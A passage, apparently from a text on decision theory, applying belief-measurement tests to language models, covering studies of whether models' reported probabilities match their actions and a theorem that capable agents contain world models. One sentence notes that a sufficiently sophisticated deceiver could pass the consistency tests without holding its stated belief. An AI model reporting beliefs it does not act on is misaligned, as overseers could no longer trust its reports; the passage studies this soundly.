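Suppose that her matching probabilities are 0.15 for April, 0.25 for May and 0.50 for no frost, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.60 for the pairs. Then s is 0.30 and c is 0.50, so b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. The positive b means that she dislikes betting on the weather, and the positive a means that she reacts too little when a bet covers two possibilities instead of one. If s were 0.40 and c 0.60, b would be 0 and a would still be 0.4, so she would be insensitive without any general aversion. She would then pay too much for bets on unlikely events and too little for bets on likely ones, which fits the survey's finding that people often prefer ambiguity when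 a win is unlikely.

The two indices do not measure belief. The farmer whose coins double in value after a frost would score 0 on both, because her matching probabilities add up correctly even though they overstate her belief in frost. At least when she has no attitude to ambiguity, the method can test for one without first settling whether her utilities depend on the weather.

### The same tests for language models

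A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to respond to written prompts. It can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so it suits tests that need many choices. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed using representation theorems to test language models. Savage's theorem is unsuitable because no finite list of choices can violate a condition like P6. Afriat's theorem and its successors apply to finite lists. One successor, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives the exact condition under which a set of portfolio choices fits some probability together with some utility function that never bends upwards.

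Andrews suggested testing the probabilities a model reports by measuring the largest sure loss they allow per unit staked. If a model reported 0.40 for frost and 0.70 for no frost, as the farmer once did, someone could stake half a unit against each and gain 0.05 whether or not there was a frost. A score of 0 means the reports fit some probability. A computer can calculate this score without knowing whether a frost occurred.

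An early result suggests that such tests can be too easy. Andrews reports that researchers gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, budgets to divide in four kinds of decision, including risky investments and food. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But the test used only two goods and few budgets, so choices had fewer chances to contradict each other than in Ahn's experiment, which used three securities and 50 rounds. Even a perfect score would show only that some goals and beliefs fit the choices, and Andrews warns that both could be terrible.

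### When a reported probability explains an action

A language model can report a probability and choose an action, but the two may be unrelated. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked when one could treat the reported probability as the belief behind the action. They proposed two conditions that a tester can check without knowing the model's utilities or examining its internal workings.

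The first condition, *sufficiency*, requires that the action add no information about the truth once we know the reported probability. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 20 of those 50 are ill, but only 10 of the other 50 are, sufficiency fails because the diagnoses separate ill patients from healthy ones better than the reports do. The reported 0.3 is correct on average, but it leaves out information that influenced the diagnoses.

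Sufficiency alone isn't enough, because a program that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy it. The second condition, *monotonicity*, requires the model's actions to shift in the right direction as its reported probability of illness rises. For each action a, let d(a) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The average of d over the model's actions must not fall as the reported probability rises. The tester doesn't know d, so they check whether any values of d satisfy this condition.

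For example, let d be 0 for ruling out the illness, 0.5 for declining to decide and 1 for diagnosing it. Suppose that when a model reports 0.2, it rules out the illness 80% of the time and declines to decide 20% of the time. When it reports 0.5, it rules out the illness 30% of the time, declines to decide 50% of the time and diagnoses it 20% of the time. The average of d is 0.1 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the condition holds for this pair.

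Yamin and colleagues proved that the two conditions hold exactly when the observed behaviour could have come from a nearly rational decision maker who believes the reported probabilities. She need not always choose the best action, because she trades off expected utility against a penalty. The penalty may, for instance, make her choose almost at random when two actions are nearly equal in value. Her utility must depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on the patient's description, one could explain any diagnosis by supposing that she likes to give it to patients of that description, and one could infer nothing about her beliefs from her actions.

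The experiments covered four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each problem had 200 patients and five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The experimenters asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

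All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability, then measured how much adding the model's action reduced the error. The error fell by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. These averages are rough, since each covers only four problems with quite different results. The models did better on monotonicity. Their actions shifted clearly in the right direction in 9 of the 16 cases, and only Llama on the fever problem clearly violated the condition.

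Another test was whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. If a language model gives a disease a probability of 0.5 among smokers and 0.2 among others, and ⅓ of patients smoke, it should give the disease a probability of 0.3 overall. The language models usually broke this rule by more than a statistical model fitted to the data did. Those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. A language model's reported probabilities can therefore explain its actions reasonably well and still violate the laws of probability, much as Elliott's theorem allows for people.

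Meeting both conditions would not prove that a model has the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues compared meeting them to failing to disprove the report, and noted that a sophisticated enough deceiver could do it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked many questions about the same case and tested whether one hidden number could account for all the answers, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief.

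The study covered three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and each of nine language models produced 16 outputs per case. Three outputs were judgments of likelihood, given as a number, as a range and on a verbal scale, and the other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

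Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. In one set, the first prompt instructed the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease, p, was at least ⅓. The second offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. The third stated that missing a case was twice as costly as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who maximized expected points would switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three, since 2p is greater than 1 − p when p is above ⅓. The other sets had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

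The analysis assigned one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to each case. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of "yes" had to rise with z according to

ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no) = α + β × ln(z ÷ (1 − z)),

where α and β could differ between questions but β had to be positive. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, the model answers "yes" about 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 0.33, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β brings the curve closer to a sharp threshold.

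Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the likelihood judgments alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the correct order. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores broadly rose with the language models' general capability. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

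The predictions for capable models also remained accurate for domains or wordings of the decision that the analysts had not used to fit the curves. For the best models, the reported probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This agrees with the small failures of sufficiency that Yamin and colleagues found in the strongest models they tested.

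Wording had a large effect on weaker models, many of which needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described in terms of a threshold or costs. The strongest model examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this effect and switched actions close to the probabilities given in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder concluded that it is useful to describe even weaker models as having degrees of belief, though the models may not hold them as probabilities.

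### Why good predictions don't settle what a belief is

The scale of the hidden number z is partly a convention. Smolin and Wilder fixed it by assuming that the reported probability equals z on average. If we doubled the odds z ÷ (1 − z) in every case and lowered each α to match, all the predicted decisions would stay the same. Doubling the odds turns 0.3 into 6/13, and both of these probabilities fitted the bets of the farmer whose coins double in value. The strongest model's response to instructed thresholds gives some reason to prefer the scale based on reported probabilities, but there is no such evidence for a model that ignores the thresholds.

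The design also doesn't show why a model's answers agree. Every prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so it might have written down an estimate each time and applied the instructed rule to it. Its answers would then agree because it did a similar calculation 16 times. An interpretivist, who holds that beliefs are whatever best makes sense of behaviour, can accept this as belief. A realist would want to know whether a lasting internal state causes the answers, which the outputs alone can't establish.

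It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the trained model alone or to the model together with its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent. One could therefore attribute a general tendency to the trained model and a more specific belief to the model together with what it has just written.

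Smolin and Wilder wrote that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their test shows only whether describing a model in terms of belief helps predict what it will do. It does help for capable models making single decisions about yes-or-no facts. When a model's 16 answers do not fit a single probability, there is little point in asking what it believes about the case.

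### What success reveals about the world

Someone can act consistently on a badly wrong belief, like the farmer who priced the frost ticket at 0.95 in a valley where frost is rare. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an agent that succeeds at what it tries to do, and proves that the agent's behaviour must contain an approximately correct model of its environment.

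In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees its current state. That state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. These *transition probabilities* never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A *policy* determines what the agent does, given its history and its goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice among several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

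Suppose that an agent has a failure rate of at most δ for all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. An observer can then use its policy to calculate an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To see how this works, imagine a farming robot with a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise a green flag, then plant the tender crop in 50 springs, of which at most k have a frost;
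- raise a red flag, then plant the tender crop in 50 springs, of which more than k have a frost.

This goal has a depth of 101 because it has one sub-goal for the flag and two for each of the 50 springs, the planting and the weather that follows. The robot can't influence the frost, so the best it can do is raise the flag for the likelier outcome. If the chance of frost is 0.3, a perfect robot raises the red flag when k is 14 or less and the green flag when k is 15 or more. An observer who tries every k sees the robot switch flags at 15 and estimates the chance of frost at 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3.

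A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ (100 × 0.9)) = √(0.42 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.07.

The estimate must therefore lie between about 0.23 and 0.37, which is enough to show that the farmer should plant the tender crop. At a depth of 21, the possible error would be about 0.15, and the estimate could exceed 0.4. Greater depth can make up for unreliability, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 would satisfy the same 0.07 bound at a depth of 901.

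The choice between flags is in effect a bet on the number of frosts, with success as the only prize, so the method resembles older ways of measuring belief. But Savage's observer infers both goals and beliefs from preferences, and those beliefs may be wrong. Richens and colleagues take the goals as given and assume the agent succeeds in the real environment, so they recover the real transition probabilities. They don't require the agent to satisfy any axioms of rational preference.

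Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in reality, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. It would then return 0.95 for the farmer with the mistaken belief, provided she followed that belief closely enough when choosing her flags.

The theorem only loosely constrains the probabilities of rare events. For a hazard with a probability of 0.01, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The farmer could therefore learn little about the chance of hail even from a robot that was very good at its tasks. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the transition probabilities to plan, even though they can be reconstructed from its policy.

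Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. Even so, the average error of the estimates shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would have predicted. The result may therefore hold for more agents than the proof covers, though the environment was small and artificial.

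The result is different for *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is best, and the same action may be best whatever the probabilities are. If a farmer's heaters cost nothing and she only wants to avoid frost tonight, she should light them whatever the chance of a clear sky. A single choice can reveal more when the observer can vary the stakes or offer a known chance for comparison, as with the urn of winning balls. In this theorem, myopic goals are either achieved or not, so the observer cannot vary the stakes, and the environment need not contain an urn.

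The original theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below ½. For goals of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ m) + 2L ÷ (3m) + 1 ÷ m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ)).

For the robot, m is 50 and L is about 0.81, so the possible error is about 0.11 instead of 0.07. The estimate could then be as high as 0.41, just over the point at which the farmer should change crops. Cifuentes also extended the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.
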